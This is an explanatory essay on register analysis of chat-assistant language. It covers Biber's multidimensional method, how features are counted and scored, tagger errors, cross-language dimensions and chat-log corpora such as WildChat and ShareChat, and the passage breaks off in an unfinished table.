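# The AI assistant's voice as a register: what multidimensional analysis shows

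## What do "register" and "assistant persona" mean?

A register is a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use. Conversation, news reporting and academic prose are registers of English, and most adults use several in a day without thinking about it. Linguists compare registers largely by counting how often texts from each situation contain pronouns, questions, nouns and other grammatical features. They then try to explain why the rates differ.

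Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, AI systems that answer written requests, now also produce a lot of English, in a manner that regular users come to recognise. Researchers have started to measure that manner with tools that linguists built for human registers. The main one is multidimensional analysis, developed by the linguist Douglas Biber in the 1980s, which places texts on scales made of grammatical features that tend to occur together. The method can locate an assistant's replies relative to, say, conversation or encyclopedia articles. It is harder to work out what situation and what relationship with the reader the assistant's grammar implies, and how training produced this.

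### Register and its neighbours

In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad describe every register in three parts: the situation, the linguistic features common in it, and the functions that connect the two. In their account, a feature is frequent in a register because its function suits what people are doing there.

Suppose someone has to move a meeting. To a colleague, they write, "hey, I can't make Tuesday after all, sorry. Does Thursday at 3 work for you?" To a committee, the same person writes, "Owing to the unavailability of the chair, the new date for the budget meeting is Thursday 16 May at 3 p.m." Both messages give the same news, but the first has "I" and "you", a contraction, an apology and a question. The second has no personal pronouns and only one verb, "is", and it replaces "I can't make" with "unavailability", a nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective).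 Most of these differences come from the situation. The colleague already knows which meeting it is and can answer at once, so a question makes sense. A committee member may read the notice days later or file it, so the notice has to name the meeting and be clear without other context.

Very few features occur in only one register. News reports and conversations both contain nouns and pronouns, but at different frequencies. A single "you" isn't enough to identify a text's register, so Biber and Conrad look for features that are pervasive across a whole sample of texts.

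Their framework for the situation has seven headings, and Gracheva (2023) reproduces it in full in *Linguistic Variation Across Texts*. The table applies the headings to the two messages and to an ordinary reply from a chat assistant.

| Situational parameter | Message to a colleague | Notice to a committee | Reply from a chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | one writer, one known reader | an official writing to a group | a software system writing to one person, often unknown |
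| Relations among participants | colleagues; the reader can answer; much shared knowledge | official roles; little exchange | the reader can answer; no settled social role; shared knowledge mostly limited to the conversation |
| Channel | writing, on a phone | writing, by email or on a noticeboard | writing, on a screen |
| Production and comprehension | quick, hardly revised; a glance is enough | planned and checked; read for the details | appears within seconds or minutes; read closely or skimmed |
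| Setting | private, nearly the same time | open to the whole group, read later | usually private, no shared place |
| Purposes | rearrange, apologise | announce, keep a record | explain, advise, draft, console |
| Topic | one meeting | one meeting | almost anything |

The framework's "purposes" heading also covers whether a text offers fact, opinion, speculation or invention, and whether it contains overt stance, which may be epistemic (how certain the writer is) or attitudinal (how the writer feels about the subject). The linguist M. A. K. Halliday's older scheme had only three headings: field (roughly, the activity and its setting), tenor (the relationship between the participants) and mode (the part that language plays). Gracheva reports complaints, some from within Halliday's own school, that such broad headings give an analyst too little to check.

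The assistant's column is the least settled of the three. The writer is neither a private person nor quite an institution, and it is unclear whether the reader is dealing with a servant, a tutor or a reference book. The replies are produced quickly but look planned, a combination found in few human registers. They also serve so many purposes that "assistant reply" may not name a single register. Biber and Conrad allow registers at any level of generality, from academic prose down to the methods sections of medical research articles, so we can treat all assistant replies as one broad register that contains narrower ones, such as help with code or consolation after a bereavement. But the broader the register, the less exactly we can describe its situation.

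Register is distinct from genre and style. Genre, in Biber and Conrad's usage, concerns the conventional structure of a complete text. If the committee notice opens with "Dear members" and closes with the secretary's name, those are genre features because each occurs once, in a fixed place, and convention explains it better than function does. Style concerns features that reflect the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period, such as a secretary's fondness for very short sentences. Biber and Conrad (2012) state in *Describing the situational characteristics of registers and genres* that this variation is independent of the situation.

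Dialect and idiolect depend on the speaker. A dialect marks a group, by region, class, age or ethnicity. For example, Americans are more likely than Britons to write "see you Thursday" without "on", whoever they are writing to. An idiolect is the set of language habits that mark one person across situations, such as using "after all" in text messages, notices and letters of condolence alike. The distinction matters for assistants because one system writes in many situations, and we don't know at the outset whether its voice is a register or an idiolect.

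### Where an assistant's default voice comes from

Developers make a chat assistant in stages, and each stage can leave marks on its language. In the first stage, pretraining, a language model learns only to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, including books, news articles, computer code and web forums. The result is a base model, which can only continue text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting human writing well requires some model of the people in it. To continue a forum thread plausibly, a system has to reproduce the participants' goals and temperaments as well as their ways of writing. The paper calls these simulated characters personas. A base model can simulate a vast number of them and has no obvious default. Given the start of a recipe or a quarrel, it will probably continue in the same vein.

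Even at this stage, the model can act as an assistant of sorts. A developer formats the input as a dialogue between a human and a character named "Assistant", and the model writes the next turn. Marks and colleagues cite an early version in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations, in which the Assistant is helpful, before the user's request. The model is still only predicting text, but the format and the samples make a helpful answer the most likely continuation.

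Instruction tuning, in the broad sense, is all the further training that makes a model answer requests reliably. Developers also call it post-training. Training on dialogues adjusts the model's parameters so that the Assistant's turns come closer to what the developer wants. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists several processes that may be part of it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the answers in a curated set of conversations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments as a score, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers may also train the model to follow a written specification of how the assistant should behave.

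Character training is the part of this work that aims at traits such as warmth, curiosity or directness. Claude 3, released in 2024, was the first Anthropic model to go through it, according to a company post quoted in Interconnects' *Character training*. Laboratories keep most of the details private, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete method in *Open Character Training*. They first write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements; the one for a humorous assistant includes a willingness to tease gently. A teacher model answers a set of prompts with the constitution provided, and the model being trained answers the same prompts without it. Training then shifts the second model towards the teacher's answers and away from its own. Afterwards the model writes reflections on its own character and holds conversations with itself, and it is trained further on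 these texts. Nobody has to specify how often the model should use pronouns or ask questions, so any change in these features is a by-product of training its character.

Anthropic's document of this kind, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), is much longer. It states that it plays a crucial part in training, but that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. So a constitution is good evidence of the voice a developer wants, but weaker evidence of the voice users meet.

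The last layer, the system prompt, involves no training. It is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic instructs the model to use a warm tone and keep replies brief. It also rules out the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", which it says sound disingenuous. Some instructions depend on the situation, as a linguist would expect. In friendly or emotional conversations, the model should avoid formatting because it makes a reply too formal and professional for the occasion. Another instruction specifies the reader, who is part of the situation in Biber and Conrad's framework. The model should treat the reader as a capable adult unless there are signs of a minor. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks prompting as the method that takes the least effort,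 and says that it works surprisingly well but has less stable effects than training.

The assistant persona is the default character that a chat model presents when no one has asked it for another role. Lu and colleagues describe this character as a helpful, honest and harmless interlocutor. Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant, a character whose lines the model produces, from the AI assistant, the whole system that people use. When a user asks for a sonnet or a reply in a pirate's voice, the same system responds, but its words may no longer be in the Assistant's own manner. A persona differs from a register in that it concerns who seems to be talking rather than the occasion for the talk.

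Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short companion to the paper by Marks and colleagues, confirms that the company trains Claude to be conversational and warm. It adds that human-like behaviour appears to be the default, and that Anthropic would not know how to train an assistant without it. If that is right, an assistant's manner comes partly from developers' decisions and partly from the pretraining text.

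### Reading grammar backwards

In register theory, the situation shapes the grammar people use. Being in a conversation, for example, leads people to use pronouns and questions. Biber and Conrad illustrate this by reversing it in a deliberately silly story, in which a person at a computer feels a sudden urge to produce pronouns and questions, realises that such language needs a conversation, and goes to find somebody to talk to.

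An analyst can still infer the situation from the language, much as a reader can usually guess whether a torn page came from a letter or a manual. Biber and Conrad do this systematically. When a count shows that a feature is unexpectedly common or rare, the analyst reconsiders the situation, especially its less obvious parts, such as the purpose. In a chat assistant's text, frequent questions and second-person pronouns would fit a writer who treats the reader as a partner in an exchange, while dense noun phrases with few pronouns would fit a writer who delivers information to people who cannot reply. The grammar would then be evidence about the rows of the table that are hard to fill in by inspection, above all the relationship between the participants.

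Work on chatbots first applied the theory by starting from a known situation and looking for the language typical of it. *Chatbots language design* (2021), which predates today's assistants, set out to find the typical features of tourist information and argued that designers should match them, since users' trust in a chatbot depends partly on whether it uses the right register. Working in reverse, from the language to the situation, means starting with less information.

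Inferring a situation from grammatical counts is fallible even with human writers, because dialect and personal habit also affect the counts, and one grammatical form can serve several functions. A deeper objection comes from van Dijk's *Society and Discourse* (2009), which argues that a social situation influences language only indirectly, through each participant's understanding of it. He calls this understanding a context model and places it in autobiographical memory, with the person's other experiences. Two people in the same meeting may therefore talk differently because one takes it for a negotiation and the other for a chat. On this view, grammar is evidence of how the speaker understands the situation, and only indirect evidence of the situation itself.

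With a trained model, the middle step is in doubt. The model may have some internal counterpart to a context model, but it has no life history of meetings and conversations to base it on, and its habits of language come from people who were in other situations. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. Those pronouns would be good evidence that a writer is human if a person had used them, but here they are evidence about the people whose writing Claude was trained on. A linguist who inferred the situation from the grammar would get the participants wrong.

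Character training causes a different difficulty because it roughly follows the order of events in Biber and Conrad's silly story. The developer chooses a manner first, and the model then uses it in whatever situation comes up. Maiya and colleagues illustrate this by asking versions of the same model where to buy steroids. All of them refuse, but the original does so in one flat sentence, a casual version says it is "not really comfortable helping with that kind of thing", and a poetic one mentions rivers that carve stone. The user, channel, topic and request are constant, so the situation cannot account for the differences in wording. Reward has a similar effect. If the people who judge answers like a certain phrase, training can make it common everywhere, including in replies where it serves no purpose.

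This does not defeat the inference, in part because the paper by Marks and colleagues also contains the best case for it. On their account, training on a given answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. A register analyst asks nearly the same question, namely what sort of character would respond that way. If Marks and colleagues are right, an assistant's grammar can be read much like dialogue in a novel, as evidence about a character and how that character stands towards the person addressed. It would not be evidence of what the underlying system takes its situation to be. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, so it is safer to conclude only that the grammar of a reply can show what relationship the text presupposes. Claims about anything behind the text need other support.

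How to interpret a text also depends on whether the model wrote it in the Assistant persona. Lu and colleagues studied versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 and concluded that training ties a model only loosely to that persona. They found that coding and how-to requests keep the model in character, while emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on its own workings reliably make it drift. A model imitating a news report at a researcher's request may not be in character at all. It also matters how the researcher obtained the text. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the prompt in the company's apps do not apply to the API, which other software uses to reach Claude. A researcher who collects replies through the API without adding instructions is therefore measuring the voice without the tone and formatting rules that shape replies in the app.

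## How does multidimensional analysis turn a text into a position?

Counting grammatical features gives an analyst dozens of separate numbers for each text. One assistant reply might contain many second-person pronouns, which are typical of conversation, and also many nouns, which are typical of reference works. The counts don't show how to weigh one against the other. To address this, multidimensional analysis first finds which features rise and fall together across a large collection of human texts. Biber set out the standard English version in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). Researchers who study AI text repeat his procedure on new material or reuse his results.

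### From a corpus to a scale

The procedure begins with a corpus, a collection of texts that represents a range of language. The corpus has to include many registers, since the analysis can find only the differences it contains. Biber used 481 texts, about 960,000 words, from 23 registers. Fifteen were kinds of printed British English, such as press reportage, academic prose and romantic fiction. Six were spoken, from telephone calls to prepared speeches, and the other two were personal and professional letters. Recent corpora are larger. In *Dimensions of Register Variation in Contemporary German*, Costa and Berber Sardinha used more than 3,000 texts and 14.8 million words from 52 registers, 19 of them spoken.

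A program called a tagger then labels each word with its part of speech. Many English words can be more than one part of speech. For example, "store" is a noun in "a corner store" and a verb in "store the bread". Further rules pick out features that take several words to recognise. In *The Textual Dimension Involved-Informational*, Reymann (2002) turned Biber's rules for his first dimension into computer code. Under the rule for "be" as a main verb, a form of "be" counts if the next word is a determiner, a possessive pronoun, a title, a preposition or an adjective, so "is ready" counts but "is rising" doesn't.

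Longer texts contain more of every feature, so the analyst divides each count by the number of words in the text and multiplies by 1,000. Twelve contractions in 800 words become 15 per 1,000. Costa and Berber Sardinha use rates per 100 words because their shortest text has only 100 words. In *Appendix C — Linguistic Features*, Le Foll divides many feature counts by the number of finite verbs instead.

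Even then, the rates differ enormously in size. Biber's texts have on average 180.5 nouns per 1,000 words but only 0.2 direct questions with words like "what" or "where". In a plain sum, the nouns would swamp the questions. The analyst therefore converts every rate into a z-score, which gives the distance from the corpus average in units of the feature's usual spread:

z = (rate in the text − mean rate in the corpus) ÷ standard deviation in the corpus

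A z-score of 0 is average, and a z-score of 2 is unusually high, whether the feature is common or rare.

Next comes factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlations. In human texts with many contractions, verbs such as "think" and "know" also tend to be frequent, while nouns tend to be scarcer. Factor analysis treats such patterns as effects of a small number of factors that nobody observes directly:

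z-score of a feature = (loading on factor 1 × factor 1) + (loading on factor 2 × factor 2) + … + a remainder

A loading, normally between −1 and 1, measures how strongly a feature belongs to a factor. Features with large loadings of the same sign tend to be frequent in the same texts. If the signs differ, one feature tends to be rare where the other is common. On the first factor in the German study, the loading is 0.83 for conversational particles and −0.64 for prepositions. If this factor were the only link between the two, their correlation would be the product of the loadings, about −0.53. The computer calculates the loadings that bring all such predictions as close as possible to the correlations in the data, without any information about which texts are conversations and which are novels.

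The analyst still has to decide how many factors to keep. Costa and Berber Sardinha settled on five with the help of a scree plot, a graph of how much variation each further factor accounts for. The curve usually falls steeply and then flattens, and factors beyond the bend add little. They also merged or dropped features that correlated with each other above 0.7, since near-duplicates can produce a factor of their own. Rotation then redescribes the factors so that each feature has a high loading on as few of them as possible. Several rotations fit the data equally well, and they chose one that lets the factors correlate.

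Analysts then set aside features with small loadings, commonly those below about 0.30 or 0.35 in size. If a feature passes the threshold on several factors, they normally count it only towards the one where its loading is largest. To interpret a factor, they ask what communicative function its remaining features might share, and check the answer by reading texts in which those features are especially common or rare. An interpreted factor is called a dimension.

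Finally, the analyst gives each text a score on each dimension:

dimension score = sum of the z-scores of features with positive loadings − sum of the z-scores of features with negative loadings

Every feature that passes the threshold counts equally, whether its loading is 0.4 or 0.9. A register's score is the average of its texts' scores. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that combines the features using Biber's published weights. Weighted and unweighted scores are on different scales, so comparing them directly is a mistake.

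### Biber's six dimensions

Biber's analysis produced six dimensions, and the table lists their main features. On four of the dimensions, no feature lowers the score, so a low score means only that the features in the middle column are rare.

| Dimension | Features that raise the score | Features that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved versus informational production | verbs of thought ("think", "know"), omitted "that", contractions, present tense, "you", "I", emphatics, questions | nouns, long words, prepositions, varied vocabulary, adjectives before nouns |
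| 2. Narrative versus non-narrative concerns | past tense, third-person pronouns, perfect aspect ("had gone"), verbs of saying, negation with "no" | none |
| 3. Explicit versus situation-dependent reference | relative clauses with "who" or "which", nominalisations, phrases joined by "and" | adverbs, especially of time and place |
| 4. Overt expression of persuasion | infinitives, "will" and "would", "must" and "should", "if" clauses, verbs such as "insist" | none |
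| 5. Abstract versus non-abstract information | passives, conjuncts such as "therefore", clauses built on past participles | none |
| 6. On-line informational elaboration | "that" clauses after verbs and adjectives, demonstratives such as "this" | none |

"Situation-dependent" language, on the third dimension, refers to a time and place that the reader or listener already knows, as in "put it over there now". "On-line" language, on the sixth, is language that people produce in real time, whether or not the internet is involved. Prepared speeches (3.4) and interviews (3.1) have the highest averages on the sixth dimension, and in both, speakers have to convey a lot of information without the chance to revise.

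These are Biber's published averages for six of his registers:

| Register | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Dim. 5 | Dim. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face conversation | 35.3 | −0.6 | −3.9 | −0.3 | −3.2 | 0.3 |
| Personal letters | 19.5 | 0.3 | −3.6 | 1.5 | −2.8 | −1.4 |
| General fiction | −0.8 | 5.9 | −3.1 | 0.9 | −2.5 | −1.6 |
| Press reportage | −15.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
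| Academic prose | −14.9 | −2.6 | 4.2 | −0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Official documents | −18.1 | −2.9 | 7.3 | −0.2 | 4.7 | −0.9 |

Zero on each dimension is the average of Biber's whole corpus, and scores only have meaning relative to that average. Scores on different dimensions also aren't directly comparable, because the first dimension combines 28 features, 23 positive and five negative, while the second combines only six. On the second dimension, fiction's score of 5.9 is high, meaning that fiction is strongly narrative, but the same score would be unremarkable on the first.

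The first dimension roughly, but not exactly, separates speech from writing. Personal letters score 19.5, which makes them far more involved than prepared speeches (2.2) or broadcasts (−4.3). A letter to a friend is written, but it shares much of the purpose of a conversation and involves a similar relationship between the participants.

One dimension is rarely enough to tell registers apart. Press reportage and academic prose score almost the same on the first dimension, but academic prose is much more abstract on the fifth and more explicit on the third. Scores also vary widely within a register. In Biber's corpus, academic texts range from −26.5 to 7.1 on the first dimension, and professional letters from −17.1 to 24.8. An assistant's reply that scores −10 on this dimension matches the average for newspaper editorials and almost matches the average for articles about hobbies, but plenty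 of individual texts from other registers have the same score. A score on one dimension can show which registers a text resembles in that respect, but it can't identify the text's register.

### Scoring a reply by hand

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant why their bread is so heavy. The following reply is invented, and has 50 words if each contraction counts as one:

> I think you're close. A dense loaf usually means that the dough needs more time, especially in a cold kitchen. It's easy to check the dough with a finger. If the dent fills slowly, your loaf is ready for the oven. If it vanishes quickly, your dough needs another hour.

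In a text of this length, each occurrence of a feature counts as 20 per 1,000 words. The table shows six features of the first dimension, standardised with Biber's means and standard deviations.

| Feature | Count | Per 1,000 words | Biber's mean | Standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-tense verbs | 9 | 180 | 77.7 | 34.3 | 3.0 |
| Second-person pronouns | 3 | 60 | 9.9 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
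| First-person pronouns | 1 | 20 | 27.2 | 26.1 | −0.3 |
| Contractions | 2 | 40 | 13.5 | 18.6 | 1.4 |
| Nouns (negative loading) | 11 | 220 | 180.5 | 35.6 | 1.1 |
| Prepositions (negative loading) | 3 | 60 | 110.5 | 25.4 | −2.0 |

The four features with positive loadings add up to 7.7. The two with negative loadings add up to −0.9, and subtracting a negative number raises the total:

7.7 − (−0.9) = 8.6

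On these six features, the reply leans towards the involved end, but the total doesn't show that individual features point in different directions. The reply has more nouns than Biber's average text, which is an informational trait, but few prepositions, because its nouns seldom form chains such as "the temperature of the air in the kitchen". "I" is slightly rarer than average, whereas "you" and "your" are far more common.

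The 8.6 is a partial score, so it isn't comparable with the scores in the table of registers. It leaves out twenty-two features, including several that appear in the reply, such as the verb "think" and the omitted "that" after it.

A full score for so short a text would still be unreliable. Deleting one "your" would lower the total by roughly 1.4 points, and adding "Where did you leave it?" at the end would raise it much more. Questions of this kind are so rare in Biber's corpus (mean 0.2, standard deviation 0.6) that one question in 55 words has a z-score of about 30, which is most of the distance between general fiction and face-to-face conversation.

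Biber's texts averaged about 2,000 words, so a single question had far less effect. The minimum length is partly a matter of judgment. Nieth and colleagues consider the features stable from 400 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) and cut all their human and AI texts to about that length. Costa and Berber Sardinha accept texts of 100 words. The type/token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, falls as a text gets longer and words recur, so it is comparable only across stretches of equal length. For this feature, Le Foll uses the first 400 words.

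Many ordinary replies from a chat assistant are too short to meet any of these standards except the German one. A researcher can join several replies into one longer text to make the rates steadier, but the score then averages across those replies. If the assistant was chatty in one reply and formal in the next, the joined text may score as moderate even though neither reply was.

### Old dimensions or new ones

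A researcher with a few hundred AI texts can project them onto Biber's dimensions by computing z-scores with Biber's means and standard deviations, then adding them up according to his lists of features. Projection needs no new factor analysis and gives each text a position relative to 23 known registers. Nieth and colleagues use it to interpret texts from seven open-source models, because their main metric, maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two sets of texts are but not how they differ.

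Projection relies on features going together in AI text as they do in human text. Biber's first dimension groups contractions with verbs of thought because people who use many of one usually use many of the other, but this may not hold for a language model. If training made "you" and "I" very frequent in an assistant's text but left its sentences dense with nouns and long words, the two tendencies would partly cancel. The text could then score near zero, next to general fiction, even though a reader would notice no resemblance. Checking the individual features and the other dimensions as well as the score guards against this mistake.

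The alternative is to run the procedure on a new corpus and extract its own dimensions. Gracheva did this with texts that 112 people had produced in seven registers, including emails, text messages, essays and business memos, and found four dimensions. Her first, "Oral elaboration vs. Information density", sounds much like Biber's, but its features and zero point come from her own corpus, so a score of 5 on her scale has no fixed equivalent on his.

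New dimensions can reveal combinations of features that Biber's corpus did not contain, which may matter a great deal for AI text. They can also mislead, because they depend heavily on which texts are chosen. If half of a corpus consists of assistant replies and the other half of student essays, the largest factor may just be the difference between those two groups, even if the researcher names it as though it were a general property of English. The average also depends on the corpus, so an assistant that looks involved among legal contracts may look informational among text messages. The method also needs many texts, because sixty-seven features form 2,211 pairs, and many of their correlations will be wrong in a small sample.

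Projection is the more direct way to find where an assistant falls among human registers, as long as the researcher checks whether the features behind a score form a familiar combination. A new factor analysis is better suited to finding out whether AI text has patterns of its own.

### Which tagger, and how much its errors matter

Biber's program, the Biber Tagger, is not publicly available. But he printed its rules in an appendix to the 1988 book, and according to *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)*, a skilled programmer can reconstruct the program from them. Nini did so in the Multidimensional Analysis Tagger (MAT), a free program that builds on a general-purpose tagger from Stanford. MAT plots a text on Biber's dimensions and assigns it to the closest of the eight text types that Biber proposed in 1989. It assigns a type even if the text is far from all eight, so the label means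 little without the distance. Researchers who study AI text often use pseudobibeR, a package for the programming language R, or its Python counterpart pybiber, which Nieth and colleagues used. Both packages count the 67 features in the output of modern language-processing software.

All these programs make mistakes. Reymann chose a tagger with a published accuracy of 96.36%, which leaves about 36 wrong labels in every 1,000 words. Some features are much harder to find than others. Reymann takes about one page to explain how to detect contractions and about six for omitted "that", since the program has to detect a missing word. A crude rule can miss a feature even when the labels are correct. Biber's rule for main-verb "be" misses the verb in "the dough is probably ready" because an adverb separates "is" from "ready". The rule would therefore undercount the verb for a writer who hedges a lot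 with "probably" and "perhaps".

An error in tagging one feature can also cause an error in another. Le Foll explains that the Biber Tagger and MAT first identify predicative adjectives, such as "ready" in "the dough is ready", and then search the remaining adjectives for attributive ones, which normally stand before a noun. A program that misses a predicative adjective may then count it as attributive. Attributive adjectives lower the first-dimension score, so the error makes the text look more informational.

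Tagging errors do little harm to a comparison if one program has tagged all the texts and errs at a similar rate on both sides. The rates may differ when one side consists of transcripts of real conversation, full of fragments and false starts, and the other of a model's tidy imitation. Nor can researchers assume that errors cancel out if they count features with pybiber and compare the result with Biber's published averages, which come from a different program. According to a Lancaster University guide to its own online tool, full comparability with the 1988 dimensions requires output from the Biber Tagger. For most researchers, the practical solution is to run a human reference corpus through the same software as the AI texts, as Nieth and colleagues did. A difference between the two sets is then much safer evidence than the distance from either to a number in Biber's tables. Costa and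 Berber Sardinha also corrected their tags before the analysis, which reduces errors but takes more labour.

### The names and age of the scales

Factor analysis groups features, and researchers then name the groups. Biber called his first dimension "involved versus informational production", Gracheva called a similar one "Oral elaboration vs. Information density", and Costa and Berber Sardinha named their first German dimension "Processuality vs. Reification". A name can carry more theory than the numbers support, as with "persuasion", Biber's name for his fourth dimension. Infinitives, "will", "should" and "if" clauses are common in persuasion, but also in instructions. The hobby articles Biber analyzed average 1.7 on this dimension, above academic prose at −0.5, presumably because they explain how to do things. An assistant that gives a lot of practical advice could therefore score high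 without trying to change anyone's mind.

In defence of the method, the scores do not depend on the names given to the dimensions. Someone who dislikes "persuasion" can ignore the word and examine the infinitives and modal verbs. Known registers provide a further check. Editorials, which argue for opinions, average 3.1 on the fourth dimension, higher than hobby articles. I take this to mean that the measurement is sounder than the labels, and that any claim about an assistant's purposes has to come from reading the texts as well as scoring them.

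Another problem is that Biber's corpus is old. The printed texts date from 1961, and most of the conversations took place among British academics in the 1960s and 1970s. A study that finds an assistant's prose more informational than Biber's press reportage is therefore comparing it with newspapers from 1961. The feature list also omits headings, bullet points and emoji, which many assistants use.

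An old scale can still work well, since the analyst only needs to measure every text in the same way. Contemporary human texts can supply new points of comparison. Nieth and colleagues used conversations from a 2014 British corpus, BBC news reports, online how-to articles, amateur fiction and introductions to computational linguistics papers. All these texts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the researchers could be fairly confident that no chatbot had written them. But new texts can't correct how the scale groups features. If contractions have since become normal in informational writing, for example, they will still count as a sign of involvement on Biber's first dimension.

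### Do the dimensions recur in other languages?

The groups of features don't seem to reflect only the habits of British writers in 1961, because similar groups appear in German. The German study is a useful test because it covers so many registers, with texts from 1990 to 2021. Its five dimensions are Processuality vs. Reification, Involved vs. Informational Production, Overt Expression of Persuasion, Evidentiality Strategy and Narrative Discourse. At least three of these clearly resemble dimensions in Biber's list.

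The first German dimension also has familiar features, with conversational particles, discourse markers, adverbs and subordinate clauses with finite verbs at one end, and prepositions, nouns, adjectives before nouns, nominalisations and long words at the other. Conversations, interviews and institutional talk have the highest scores. Register accounts for about 78% of the variation in scores, which is a close fit for a scale that the computer derived without any information about registers.

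Costa and Berber Sardinha compare their results for German with earlier ones for English, Spanish and Portuguese. In all four languages, they find a dimension that separates oral from literate language and another that separates narrative from everything else. They propose both as possible universals, but they regard the form of the evidential dimension as specific to German.

Some of the resemblance may come from the method, because Costa and Berber Sardinha started from Biber's feature list and considered earlier analyses when they named their dimensions. However, a shared list does not determine which features will correlate, and the oral and narrative dimensions came from those correlations. The comparison is also narrow, since the four languages are related and have long shared institutions such as newspapers, universities and novels. Linguists have also applied the method to Korean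 and Somali, and evidence from unrelated languages is stronger support for a claim about human language in general.

The resemblance is limited in German, where much of what Biber's first dimension combines is split between two dimensions, one for language produced during interaction and one for personal involvement. First-person pronouns, for instance, load at only 0.36 on the first German factor. An assistant's German reply might therefore show personal involvement without the features of live talk, and a single English score would blur that difference. Scores from one language do not carry over to another, and researchers who measure AI text in Czech use dimensions extracted from Czech.

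## Where does the assistant fall when it holds a conversation?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study placing a chat assistant's ordinary replies on Biber's dimensions, even though answering users is most of what it does. The closest studies measure conversations that researchers asked a model to write or act out. In the most detailed of these, the models' language was less involved than people's informal speech but more involved than newspapers or academic prose.

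### Four kinds of text

Studies of "AI language" measure at least four different kinds of text. An ordinary reply is what an assistant writes when a user wants help. A requested conversation is a dialogue that the model is told to write or play a part in. In a continuation, the model extends a human text in the same style. A commissioned text is an essay, article or story that fits a description in the prompt. *Register alignment of ChatGPT-generated academic texts*, for example, compares 100 commissioned texts in the style of journal articles and textbooks with 100 human ones.

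Only ordinary replies are in the assistant's own voice. Scores for the other three also depend on how well the model imitates something else. If a model is asked to write casual speech and produces dense, noun-heavy sentences, it may be keeping its usual habits or it may be bad at casual speech, and the score would be the same in both cases.

Ordinary replies can include text the user asked the assistant to write. If a user asks for a cover letter, the assistant may write "Here's a draft", then the letter, then an offer to shorten it. The letter is probably the longest part, but only the opening and the offer show how the assistant addresses the user. Researchers measuring the assistant's voice in real chats would have to separate the requested text from the conversation around it, or at least exclude requests for writing.

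### The chat logs that could answer the question

Such a study would have plenty of material. *WildChat* (2024) describes about a million conversations between ChatGPT and users at 204,736 internet addresses. The conversations average 2.52 exchanges, and only 3.7% go beyond ten. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), 478,498 of the transcripts are in English, almost a thousand times as many texts as Biber had.

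Ai2, the research institute behind WildChat, collected the conversations by running two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for AI developers. Programmers are therefore probably over-represented among the users. One chatbot used GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4, both through OpenAI's API, so the replies lack whatever instructions OpenAI adds in its own app. This may be why, according to Ai2, GPT-4 might identify itself as GPT-3 in WildChat but gives its version correctly in ChatGPT's web interface.

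Later collections cover newer models. *WildChat 4.8M Full* extends to August 2025 and consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4o. It needs some cleaning because a few users sent empty messages, and the model sometimes replied as if they had asked a question. *WildChat-50m* takes the original users' prompts and adds replies from more than 50 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A researcher could use it to compare the voices of many models on the same requests.

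*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 142,808 conversations that people made public through share links. The conversations date from April 2023 to October 2025 and come from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. The replies come from the companies' own products, so they reflect the system prompts and search tools that users encounter. But people choose what to share, and they are more likely to share a funny or impressive exchange than a dull one. The collection is also uneven, with 102,740 conversations from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude.

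The average reply in ShareChat is long enough to score. It has 1,230 tokens for ChatGPT, 803 for Gemini and 576 for Claude, and Nieth and colleagues regard 400 as enough for stable counts. But the spread is larger than the average for each assistant, so a few very long replies must be pulling the averages up, and many replies will still be too short to score alone.

Formatting is a harder problem, because the standard tagging programs expect running prose. A reply about heavy bread might include the sentence "Your oven may be too cool", which has a second-person pronoun, a modal verb and "be" as a main verb. All three raise the score on Biber's first dimension. In a bulleted list, the same advice might read "Low oven temperature", which has an adjective and two nouns and lowers the score. The list therefore looks more informational, although the advice and the reader are the same. Headings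 have a similar effect. If list items have no full stops, a program may also run several of them together into one long sentence and misread the grammar.

Code causes tagging errors. In a line of Python such as "for item in basket", a tagger will probably count "for" and "in" as prepositions and the variable names as nouns. An "if" in a program can be mistaken for a conditional clause, which counts towards Biber's fourth dimension, persuasion. Code should clearly be removed before the analysis. Lists are a harder case because they may well be part of the assistant's style. A study should score the replies twice, once with the lists and once with only the full paragraphs, and report both results.

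Biber's 67 features include no category for imperatives, so even perfect tagging would not identify "check the dough" or "restart the router" as imperatives. Such sentences are among the most typical of a helpful assistant.

### What the situation predicts

Without a direct measurement, we can still use register theory to make a prediction. A chat with an assistant is typed and interactive, and the assistant usually writes to one stranger, whose request it has to meet. Yan and colleagues sorted the requests in ShareChat by topic and found that 39.6% sought information. Technical help accounted for 12.4%, writing for 10.1%, practical guidance for 8.4% and self-expression for 8.1%. Most of the rest were too vague to classify.

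The table lists how each part of this situation should affect the grammar of a reply if the assistant's language suits its circumstances as human registers do.

| Part of the situation | Features it should favour | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
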